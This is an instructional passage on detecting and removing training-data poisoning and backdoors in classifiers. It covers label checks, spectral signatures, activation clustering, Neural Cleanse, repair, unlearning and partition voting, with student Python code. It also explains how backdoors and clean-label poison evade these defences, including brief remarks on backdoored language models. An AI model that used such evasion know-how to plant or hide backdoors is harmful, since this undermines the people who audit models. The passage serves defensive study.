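
The simplest method is to compare each image's recorded label with a model's prediction and flag the image if they disagree. The prediction should come from a model that wasn't trained on that image, because a flexible model can memorise a wrong label and repeat it. To get such predictions, you can split the training set into five equal parts, called *folds*, train a model on four of them, and use it to predict the labels of the fifth. You then repeat this with each of the other folds held out.

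Students can set `RATE = 0.10` and add these lines to the end of the script:

```python
from sklearn.model_selection import StratifiedKFold, cross_val_predict

def label_check(X, y, poisoned):
    folds = StratifiedKFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=SEED)
    guess = cross_val_predict(models()["forest"], X, y, cv=folds)
    flagged = guess != y
    print("poison flagged:", (flagged & poisoned).sum(),
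          "of", poisoned.sum(),
          " false alarms:", (flagged & ~poisoned).sum())

label_check(X_train, y_flip, y_flip != y_train)   # flipped labels
label_check(X_back, y_back, y_back != y_train)    # backdoor
```

Suppose the models classify 90% of the digits correctly, and the attacker has flipped 800 of the 8,000 labels at random. The models misclassify 10% of the 7,200 correctly labelled images, so the check wrongly flags 720 of them. They classify 720 of the 800 flipped images correctly, and the check flags all of those. It misses one of the other 80 only if the wrong prediction matches the false label, which happens about 9 times if the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. The check therefore flags about 791 flipped images and 720 clean ones, so roughly half of its flags are right.

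In general, let $e$ be the flip rate, $a$ the models' accuracy and $K$ the number of classes. The check finds a share $r$ of the flips, and the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{e\,r}{e\,r+(1-e)(1-a)},\qquad\text{where}\qquad r=1-\frac{1-a}{K-1}.$$

A more accurate model makes the check much more reliable. The random forest's published accuracy with 10% flips was 94.4%, which would cut the false alarms to about 403 and make 66% of the flags correct. Rarer poison makes the flags less reliable. With 1% flips and a 90% accurate model, the check would flag 871 images, including 79 of the 80 flips, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

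Inspecting the flagged images by eye still means looking at far fewer images than the whole set. Deleting them all without looking is riskier, because the false alarms are mostly unusual digits, and a model needs some of those to learn from.

The calculation assumes that labels are flipped at random. If an attacker relabels 480 of 800 zeros as ones, most zeros in every fold are labeled 1, and the models learn to classify zeros as ones. The check then accepts most of the 480 false labels and flags most of the 320 correct ones.

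### Why the check misses a backdoor

The same thing happens with a backdoor, even at a low poison rate. At 10%, the script stamps 800 images and labels them 0. When the check holds out one fold, the other four still contain about 640 stamped images, so the model learns that a white square means 0. It then predicts 0 for the stamped images in the held-out fold, matching their false labels.

If the backdoor works 99% of the time, the check flags only about 8 of the 800 poison samples. If the model's clean accuracy is 94%, the check would also flag 432 clean images, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be poisoned. The check is therefore less likely to flag a stamped image (1%) than a clean one (6%).

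An owner can avoid this by training the checking model on data without the trigger. Turner and colleagues, for example, scored a poisoned set with a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images. If the owner knows where each example came from, it is easier to keep each supplier's examples together in one fold, using scikit-learn's `GroupKFold`. If a single supplier planted the backdoor, the model that checks that supplier's images was trained without the trigger and will classify a stamped 3 as a 3. Grouping fails if the attacker contributes through several accounts, and neither method helps against a clean-label backdoor.

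### Outlier filters and value caps

A value cap rejects or trims any number outside an allowed range. The cap weakened the attack on the class averages, but it has no effect on the white square, because white is a normal brightness for a pixel.

Outlier filters are more flexible. They give every example a score for how unusual it is and discard the highest-scoring ones, for instance the top 5% of each class. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, compare five ways of scoring:

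- the distance from the average of the example's class;
- the same distance, but only along the line that joins the two class averages;
- the loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included;
- the distance to the fifth-nearest other example;
- how much of the example remains after subtracting the main patterns of variation in the data.

Like the label check, the loss score misses backdoor poison, because the poison samples have a low loss once the model has learned the backdoor.

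Poison can also distort the statistics used to detect it. In the example with class averages, ten points at +10 joined 100 clean points with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The poison is 11 clean standard deviations from the clean average. But the owner can only measure the mixture, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.3, so the poison appears to be only 3.0 standard deviations from the average. With twenty such points, the distance drops to 2.2 standard deviations, and a filter that discards everything beyond three keeps them all. The median is distorted less, since twenty points at +10 move it only from −1 to about −0.75.

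The filters that Koh and colleagues considered stopped all the existing attacks they tried, which were not designed to evade filters. When they designed attacks to get past the filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

Filters also discard harmless examples that are merely unusual. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) criticizes outlier detection in general because it looks for unusual data without regard to any particular wrong prediction, so it can pick out examples that did nothing to cause the error.

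*Beta poisoning* is an indiscriminate attack whose poison samples look like an average member of one class but carry the label of another. They lie close together near the middle of a class, so a distance filter that discards isolated points keeps them. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) reverses this rule by flagging points that lie unusually close to their neighbours. A second defence flags any example that carries one label but lies within a set distance of the other class's average. Both defences found every poison sample on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with no false alarms.

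Those perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Each task had two classes (4 and 6, or aeroplanes and ships), a fifth of the data was poison, and the researchers chose the distance thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which examples are poisoned. A closeness threshold between 3 and 5 worked, while a lower one missed poison and a higher one caused false alarms. A third defence compared the majority label among an example's near neighbours with the majority in a wider circle. It found all the poison on MNIST, but only 54.5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, partly because clean examples near the class boundary also have mixed neighbours. The fourth, which clusters examples by their distance from the other class's average, did almost as well as the best two. All four rely on patterns specific to this one attack, and Gulciftci and Gursoy leave other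 attacks, including ones designed to evade the defences, to future work.

### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

An owner can measure how an example affects the model instead of judging whether it looks odd. Nelson and colleagues proposed this defense, called *reject on negative impact* (RONI), together with their dictionary attack. The defender trains a small filter with and without the message in question and rejects the message if adding it causes many more errors on a set of test messages. Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 20 messages and test sets of 50, with five repetitions, and report that RONI greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack.

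The training sets are tiny so that the harm from a single poisoned example is visible. In a set of 20 messages, one message is 5% of the data, so a message containing a whole dictionary can do visible damage. In a large training set, the harm from one example is too small to measure. At a 20% flip rate on MNIST, 1,600 label flips lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7.05 percentage points, an average of 0.004 points per flip. The smallest change a test set of 2,000 images can show is 0.05 points.

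RONI is therefore suited to detecting attacks in which each poison sample does a lot of harm by itself. It may miss attacks whose samples do little individually and cause a wrong prediction only in combination, according to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). A variant measures the effect on a single target input instead of overall accuracy, but the defender has to know which input the attacker is targeting. RONI is also slow, and according to *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), it can overfit when the data set is small compared with the number of features.

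RONI does not detect backdoors. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain that the defender has no test inputs with the trigger, and the poison doesn't harm performance on ordinary inputs. They add that RONI needs about as many training runs as there are training examples, which rules it out for deep networks.

### Spectral signatures

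A backdoored network puts a stamped 3 and a real 0 in the same class for different reasons, and this difference can show up in its representations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a way to find it:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all examples with one label and compute their representations $\phi(x_i)$ in one of the later layers.
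3. Subtract the average representation $\bar\phi$ from each.
4. Find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. This is the *top singular vector* of the matrix that has one centred representation per row.
5. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, $\tau_i=\big((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the largest amount of poison the defender expects.
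7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new network on what remains.

The method works when the poison lies far enough from the clean examples to determine $v$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poison's share *of the class* and $\Delta$ the difference between the average representations of poison and clean examples. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ in the direction of $\Delta$. If this exceeds the natural variation in the class by enough, $v$ points roughly along $\Delta$. The average $\bar\phi$ lies close to the clean majority, so the poison scores high. With 10% poison, the typical poison sample is nine times as far from $\bar\phi$ as the centre of the clean group is, and its score is 81 times as high because the distance is squared.

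Suppose neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that if

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

some threshold on the score misplaces less than a share $\varepsilon$ of each group. The required distance is 7.7$\sigma$ at 10% poison and 24.5$\sigma$ at 1%, so rare poison has to stand out more. The method can succeed at smaller distances, but without this guarantee.

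They tested it on CIFAR-10. In each run, they took 250 or 500 images (5% or 10% of a class) from one class, added a small mark such as a single pixel or an X, and labelled them as another class. Before the defence, the attack succeeded on between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images. After one round of removal and retraining, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's in all 16 of the main runs, and accuracy on unmarked images stayed between 92% and 93%. The removal left at most seven poison images in runs that started with 500, but as many as 57 in runs that started with 250.

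Most of the leftover poison was in runs where the network had learned the backdoor poorly. The run with 57 poisoned images left had an attack success rate of 74%, while the eight runs with success rates above 95% had none left. This helps the defender, because the poison that the method misses tends to be less effective.

The method depends on the representations. When Tran and colleagues applied the same steps to raw pixels, the mark was too faint to detect among the ordinary differences between photographs. The method also worked on a more varied class. When they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class, it still removed all the poison from that class in each of the eight runs they report.

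The method discards many clean images because it removes a fixed number from every class, whether or not the class contains poison. If the defender allows for 500 poison images, the method removes 750 from each of ten classes, or 7,500 in all. Even if these include all 500 poison images, only one in 15 of the removed images is poison.

Students can try the method by setting `RATE = 0.01`, rerunning the script, and training a small network on the backdoored digits. At this rate, the 80 stamped images make up about 9% of the class labelled 0. At 10%, the 800 stamped images would make up half of the class, so stamped and clean images would lie equally far from the class average and the score could not separate them.

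```python
from sklearn.neural_network import MLPClassifier

net = MLPClassifier(hidden_layer_sizes=(128,), random_state=SEED)
net.fit(X_back, y_back)
hidden = np.maximum(0, X_back @ net.coefs_[0] + net.intercepts_[0])
poisoned = y_back != y_train

for label in range(10):
    members = np.flatnonzero(y_back == label)
    centred = hidden[members] - hidden[members].mean(axis=0)
    v = np.linalg.svd(centred, full_matrices=False)[2][0]
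    score = (centred @ v) ** 2
    removed = members[np.argsort(score)[-120:]]
    print(label, "poison removed:", poisoned[removed].sum(),
          "of", poisoned[members].sum())
```

A random choice of 120 images labelled 0 would contain about 11 of the 80 poisoned images. The method should find many more, but a network with one hidden layer may not amplify the square enough for this to work. In that case, $v$ could capture differences in how people write a zero, such as whether it is round or narrow.

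### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues start from the same idea but split each class into two groups instead of ranking its members. They take the activations of the last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers per example, and run *k-means*, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters by distance.

On MNIST, the researchers used Gu and colleagues' backdoor, which makes a model classify each digit as the next one. With 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean data with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, worse than the 90% from flagging nothing. The method's accuracy stayed above 99.8% when the researchers merged 7, 8 and 9 into one class. It also made no errors on traffic signs with a fake sticky note, or on positive film reviews that ended in a made-up signature and were labelled "negative".

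K-means splits even a class without poison into two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues compared three criteria on ten classes, each with and without poison. One is the *silhouette score*, which measures how much closer the points are to their own cluster than to the other one. Another is *exclusionary reclassification*, in which the defender retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. The score is the number of examples that get their recorded label, divided by the number that get the most common other label.

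| Criterion | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Exclusionary reclassification score | 0–0.13 | 3.5–316 |

Only the last criterion separates poisoned from clean data by a wide margin. It works because a network that never trained on the poison classifies a stamped 3 as a 3. It is also the slowest, since each suspect cluster needs a new training run. The size rule fails when the attacker adds a lot of poison. In the script's backdoor at a 10% rate, half of the examples labelled 0 are poison, and the rule takes an even split as a sign of a clean class.

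A defender who has found the poison can delete it and retrain the model from scratch, or correct the poison's labels and continue training. The second method repaired the MNIST network in 14 epochs, while retraining from scratch took 80.

The method fails when the two groups overlap. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, where the representations of poisoned and clean images do not separate well.

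### Poison with correct labels

Clean-label poison is harder for both methods to detect because the poison belongs to the class whose label it carries. In a test from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the researchers hid 100 poison images in a class of about 800 and told the defender which class it was. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of these was poison, whereas a random selection would have included at least 15 poison images on average. The poison was apparently closer to the middle of the class than ordinary images.

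*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compared newer defences on four clean-label backdoors. Each attack poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a tenth of the target class. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by first estimating the normal spread of each class in a way that poison can't easily distort. FLARE uses all hidden layers instead of one. The table shows attack success rates after each defence.

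| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | SAGE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 13% | 5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 27% | 7% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 46% | 10% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 34% | 7% |

Activation clustering worked very well against one attack but had no effect on the other three. FLARE discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%, although its other figures look best. SAGE kept clean accuracy above 92%, but attacks still succeeded 27–46% of the time.

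SAGE needs a small set of examples that an expert has verified, and unlike the usual trusted set, this one includes known poison. The standard version has 22 images: two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poison samples. A network trained on a different data set turns every image into a vector. For each unverified image $i$, SAGE then computes

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j}e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

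where the sums run over the verified images, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ (at most 1), and $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image if $\hat g_i$ is at least 0.5. With $\tau=13$, about the value in one of the paper's tests, an image with similarity 0.9 to the two poison samples and 0.6 to the 20 clean ones scores 0.83.

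SAGE did better against targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of 500 poison images on average and removed between 769 and 995 images, so 35–51% of the images it removed were clean. The next table compares SAGE with three other defences against gradient matching that changes pixels by up to 16 levels. *Deep k-NN* flags images whose label differs from the most common label among their neighbours, *Meta-Sift* ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and *EPIC* drops images that are isolated during training.

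| Defence | Images removed | Poison among them (of 500) | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE is clearly the best detector here, but the attack success rates are difficult to interpret. Deep k-NN removed less than half a percent of the data and left 461 of the 500 poison images in place, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10% and clean accuracy fell by almost five points. Something other than the removals probably differed between the defended and undefended training runs. Removing 225 random images and retraining in the same way would show how much of the drop in attack success comes from detection. Each success rate is also based on only 20 trials.

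Assembling the verified set may take more work than its size of 22 images suggests. Han and colleagues cite a study by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poison images with altered pixels and correct labels. At a 1% poison rate, an inspector who catches 14% of the poison has to examine about 1,400 images on average to find two poison images. Even a perfect inspector would need to examine about 200. SAGE is therefore most practical after investigators have found some poison.

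Zeng and colleagues found that five defences that rely on an ordinary trusted set failed when less than 1% of the set was poison. For one of them, a single poison image among 100 trusted ones made it worse than guessing. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE with poison among its clean examples, or against poison designed to evade it. SAGE removed a few hundred clean images when its clean examples were chosen two per class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when they were picked at random.

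### Keeping records of the data

Records of where data came from and who changed them, called *provenance*, can expose tampering that leaves no statistical trace. The simplest record is a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel or label changes the hash completely. Students can print one for the clean training set:

```python
import hashlib
print(hashlib.sha256(X_train.tobytes() + y_train.tobytes()).hexdigest())
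```

Replacing `y_train` with `y_flip` gives a different hash even if the attack flipped only one label. But a hash only shows whether the data have changed since somebody computed it, so it will still match if the poison was already there. An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash also escapes notice, so the owner should store the hash somewhere else or sign it.

Saving every version of a data set lets the owner compare two versions line by line and retrain from the last one known to be good. If the owner also logs who changed the data and when, and a flagged image turns out to be poison, they can examine everything from the same account. They can also use the log to group the data by supplier for a label check that holds out one supplier at a time. These methods don't identify poison from a contributor the owner has no reason to suspect.

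The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies abroad. It recommends much the same controls, advising organisations to track provenance, verify data with hashes, digitally sign trusted revisions and restrict access.

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison their training data. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

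## Checking the trained model and limiting the damage

An owner who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have the training data to search, and an owner who has already trained on suspect data may discover the problem too late to filter the data. Both can still test the model, try to repair it, or replace it with one whose predictions a few poison samples cannot change.

### What ordinary tests reveal

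Overall accuracy on a trusted test set exposes widespread damage, such as the seven points that logistic regression lost when a fifth of its labels were flipped. Flips concentrated in one class are easier to find in a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Students can add these lines to the end of the script to compare two attacks:

```python
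from sklearn.metrics import confusion_matrix

y_zero = y_train.copy()
zeros = np.flatnonzero(y_train == 0)
y_zero[zeros[:int(0.6 * len(zeros))]] = 1    # 60% of zeros become ones

for name, X_fit, y_fit in [("zeros relabelled", X_train, y_zero),
                           ("backdoor", X_back, y_back)]:
    forest = models()["forest"].fit(X_fit, y_fit)
    print(name)
    print(confusion_matrix(y_test, forest.predict(X_test)))
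```

The test set contains 197 zeros. If the model trained on relabelled zeros classifies all of them as ones, its overall accuracy falls by just under ten points, and the confusion matrix shows every image in the row for 0 under the column for 1. An attack on only the slashed zeros, 5% of the class in the earlier example, would lower accuracy by about half a point. A drop that small is easy to dismiss as noise, but ten zeros in the column for 8 would stand out.

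The test labels have to be trustworthy. If the owner takes the test set from the same poisoned source, 60% of its zeros also carry the label 1, and the model's mistakes count as correct answers.

The backdoored model's matrix should look almost normal, because no test image contains the square. The model's ordinary mistakes may not lean towards the target class either. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) reports that this sign consistently failed on one of its backdoored models, a traffic-sign classifier.

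### Reconstructing the trigger

An owner who doesn't know the trigger can search for one. Wang and colleagues base their search on the shortcut that a backdoor creates into the target class. In the linear classifier described earlier, each white corner pixel closed the gap between the scores for 3 and 7 by 1. The 3 in that example started with a gap of 6, so the model classifies it as a 7 after seven corner pixels turn white. If the most effective pixels for another class close a gap of 6 by only 0.2 each, changing the prediction to that class takes 31 pixels.

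For each class $t$, the method looks for the smallest change that sends images of every other class to $t$. A *mask* $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far a pattern $\Delta$ replaces the original image. The defender solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_j m_j,\qquad x'_j=(1-m_j)\,x_j+m_j\,\Delta_j,$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images. The loss is low when the model assigns the altered images to $t$, and the sum of the mask values is low when the change covers few pixels. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. The sum of the mask values is then the size $s_t$ of the reconstructed trigger.

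The defender repeats this for every class and checks whether one size is unusually small. With $\tilde s$ for the median size, the *anomaly index* of class $t$ is

$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\tilde s|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{median}_k|s_k-\tilde s|}.$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

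Suppose the sizes for ten digits are 12, 48, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 70, 74 and 80. The median is 61, and the median distance from it is 7.5, so the denominator is 11.1. The class with size 12 has an index of 4.4, while the next smallest has 1.2. The outlier distorts the ordinary average and standard deviation, which would put that class only about 2.5 standard deviations from the average.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four by stamping a white square on 10–20% of the training images. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean models were all below 2. On MNIST, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the real 4-by-4 square and had a size of 12 rather than 16.

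The reconstruction doesn't always resemble the attacker's trigger. For one of the face-recognition models from the earlier attack, the real trigger had a size of 3,481, but the search found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image. Finding that pattern is enough reason to reject the model, but a defender can't rely on it to predict what the attacker's trigger will look like.

The method can also flag clean classes. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the threshold by chance. With ten classes, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm, and with 1,283 classes there would be about 29 false alarms. In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 clean classes along with the real target. But it flagged none in the clean version of the model, so the normal distribution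 is only a rough guide.

### Triggers that the search misses

The search works best when a small pattern, the same on every image, sends all classes to one target. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker departs from this:

- **A larger trigger.** On traffic signs, the method stopped working when the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit on MNIST was 18% of the image.
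- **Several target classes.** If many classes have small triggers, none of them is an outlier. The method coped with three target classes on MNIST and with eight of 43 on traffic signs.
- **Several triggers for one class.** With nine squares in different places, one search found only one of them. Three rounds of searching and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.
- **A trigger that works on only some classes.** The defender has to search every pair of source and target classes separately, which multiplies the cost by the number of classes.

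Gu and colleagues' backdoor that turned each digit into the next one is an extreme case, because its trigger doesn't send all digits to a single class. A search of all 90 pairs should still find it, because only ten of the pairs have the shortcut.

According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse's optimisation can get stuck on a poor solution and miss even the patch backdoors it was designed to detect. It can also find a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern looked like an aeroplane, so the model's prediction of "aeroplane" was little evidence of an attack.

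### How detectors do now

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that gave teams a mix of clean and backdoored models to tell apart. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists trigger-reconstruction results from 17 rounds between 2020 and 2024. The score is the *AUC*, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best reconstruction methods scored 0.91 to 0.93 in the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and 2021, 0.86 in a later one, and only 0.71 in a round on network security.

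Two methods scored 1.00 in an April 2024 round on language models. But Reese and colleagues also write that large language models make traditional detection obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Both can be true if the backdoors in that round were much simpler than those an attacker could choose. Detectors also did worse outside the round they were built for. One team's image detector did well on its own round but poorly on the rounds before and after it.

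Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. They tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors on models trained on small images. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks but missed successful clean-label Narcissus attacks. The survey helps explain why published results look better. Most defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence.

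Accuracy can also make a detector look better than it is. If one of ten classes is a target, a detector that flags nothing is still 90% accurate. *Isolate Trigger* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, found that most methods had fairly high accuracy but often missed the target classes. Some classic methods did particularly badly on large triggers such as a wave over the whole image.

### Repairing the model

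Retraining from scratch works if the owner has the data and has found all the poison. Any missed poison can put the backdoor back, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*. An owner who downloaded the model without its original training data has to modify the existing model instead.

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model on trusted data. Wang and colleagues compared this with a version in which they added the reconstructed trigger to 20% of the trusted images and kept the correct labels. In both cases, they trained for one pass over the data, usually a tenth of the original training set. The table shows attack success rates with the attacker's real trigger.

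| Model | Before repair | Clean images only | With reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 93.37% | 0.57% |
| Traffic signs | 97.40% | 95.69% | 0.14% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% |
| Faces, neuron-based attack (square) | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% |
| Faces, neuron-based attack (watermark) | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

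Training on clean images hardly affected the four ordinary backdoors. As in the linear classifier, it probably changes the weights that respond to the trigger very little, whereas training on correctly labeled images with the reconstructed trigger corrects those weights. This second method lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.6 points, on traffic signs. Longer training on clean images might have removed more of the backdoors. Backdoors in language models did fade under clean training, though at very different speeds.

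*Pruning* switches off the neurons that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. In the traffic-sign network, switching off 30% of one layer brought the attack success rate close to zero but lowered clean accuracy by five points. Pruning an earlier layer worked better. On all four ordinary backdoors, it brought the attack success rate below 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

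Pruning worked badly where the reconstruction was poor. In the neuron-based attack with the square trigger, switching off 30% of the neurons cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, the only figure the owner would have seen. The attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

Reese and colleagues measure a repair by its *fidelity*, which combines the share of the attack removed with the share of clean accuracy kept:

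$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

ASR is the attack success rate. The traffic-sign repair with the reconstructed trigger has a fidelity of 0.96, and the one with clean images alone has a fidelity of 0.02. But an owner can calculate fidelity only for a trigger they know. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, since a repaired model may keep weaknesses nobody has tested for.

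Larger tasks make repair harder. Abad and colleagues found that NAD, which fine-tunes a model on clean data under the guidance of a separately tuned copy, left an average attack success rate of about 25% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, NAD severely reduced accuracy on clean images. The only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K was Meta-Sift, which selects clean training data and so cannot help someone who has only the model. Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, which they say probably made some look worse than they are.

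An owner can also block suspicious inputs while repairing the model. Wang and colleagues rejected any input that strongly activated the neurons linked to the reconstructed trigger. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, this filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images for the ordinary backdoors, but 28.5% for one of the neuron-based attacks.

### Unlearning

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of particular training examples with less computation than retraining. Ideally, the result is equivalent to a model retrained without those examples (*Delta-Influence*, 2024). Much of the interest in unlearning came from privacy law, where a person asks a company to remove their data and the company knows which records those are.

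After a poisoning attack, the owner often knows only some of the poisoned examples. If the owner finds 400 out of 500, even perfect unlearning of those 400 gives the same model as training with the other 100 still in the data, and that model may still have the backdoor. Schoepf and Foster designed an unlearning method for this situation. It lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on.

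Unlearning can fail even when the owner knows every poison sample, because practical methods only approximate retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that current methods often leave the effects of poison behind. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on label flips and backdoors, assuming that the owner had identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the attack and its settings. One method preserved a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 flipped examples but not 5,000. An owner should therefore measure the attack success rate again after unlearning, using the real trigger if it is known.

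### Limiting what each sample can do

An owner who hasn't trained the model yet can limit the influence of poison without finding any of it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. Each poison sample can then change at most one vote.

Suppose 101 models vote on an image of a 3. Sixty vote for 3, thirty for 8, and eleven for other digits. In the worst case, an inserted sample moves one vote from 3 to 8 and narrows the lead by two. After 14 insertions the vote is 46 to 44, so 3 still wins. A fifteenth could produce a tie at 45, which the owner has to break by some fixed rule. With $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the number of insertions that can't change the result, however ties break, is

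$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-1}{2}\right\rfloor=\left\lfloor\frac{60-30-1}{2}\right\rfloor=14.$$

Deleting a sample also counts as one change. Altering an existing sample counts as two, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may go into a different part. The vote above therefore withstands seven altered samples.

The guarantee applies even though the owner counts the votes after any poisoning has happened. If an attacker inserted up to 14 of the samples, removing them could change at most 14 votes, so clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only the effect of the poison.

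Each sample's own content has to decide which part it goes into. If the owner dealt samples out in order, one insertion would shift all the later ones and change many models. Levine and Feizi use a hash for this reason. They also sort each part and fix the random seeds, so that the same data always produce the same model. This code applies the method to the script's backdoored data:

```python
import hashlib

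def partition_votes(X, y, X_new, k=101):
    part = np.array([int(hashlib.sha256(row.tobytes()).hexdigest(), 16) % k
                     for row in X])
    votes = np.zeros((len(X_new), 10), dtype=int)
    for i in range(k):
        model = LogisticRegression(max_iter=300)
        model.fit(X[part == i], y[part == i])
        votes[np.arange(len(X_new)), model.predict(X_new)] += 1
    return votes

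votes = partition_votes(X_back, y_back, X_test)
ranked = np.sort(votes, axis=1)
safe = np.maximum(0, (ranked[:, -1] - ranked[:, -2] - 1) // 2)
print("accuracy of the vote:", np.mean(votes.argmax(axis=1) == y_test))
print("insertions tolerated, median image:", np.median(safe))
```

The drawback is that each model learns from very few images. Dividing 8,000 images among 101 models leaves about 79 for each, or about eight of each digit. Levine and Feizi's results show how much this matters. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and guaranteed.

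| Data set | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

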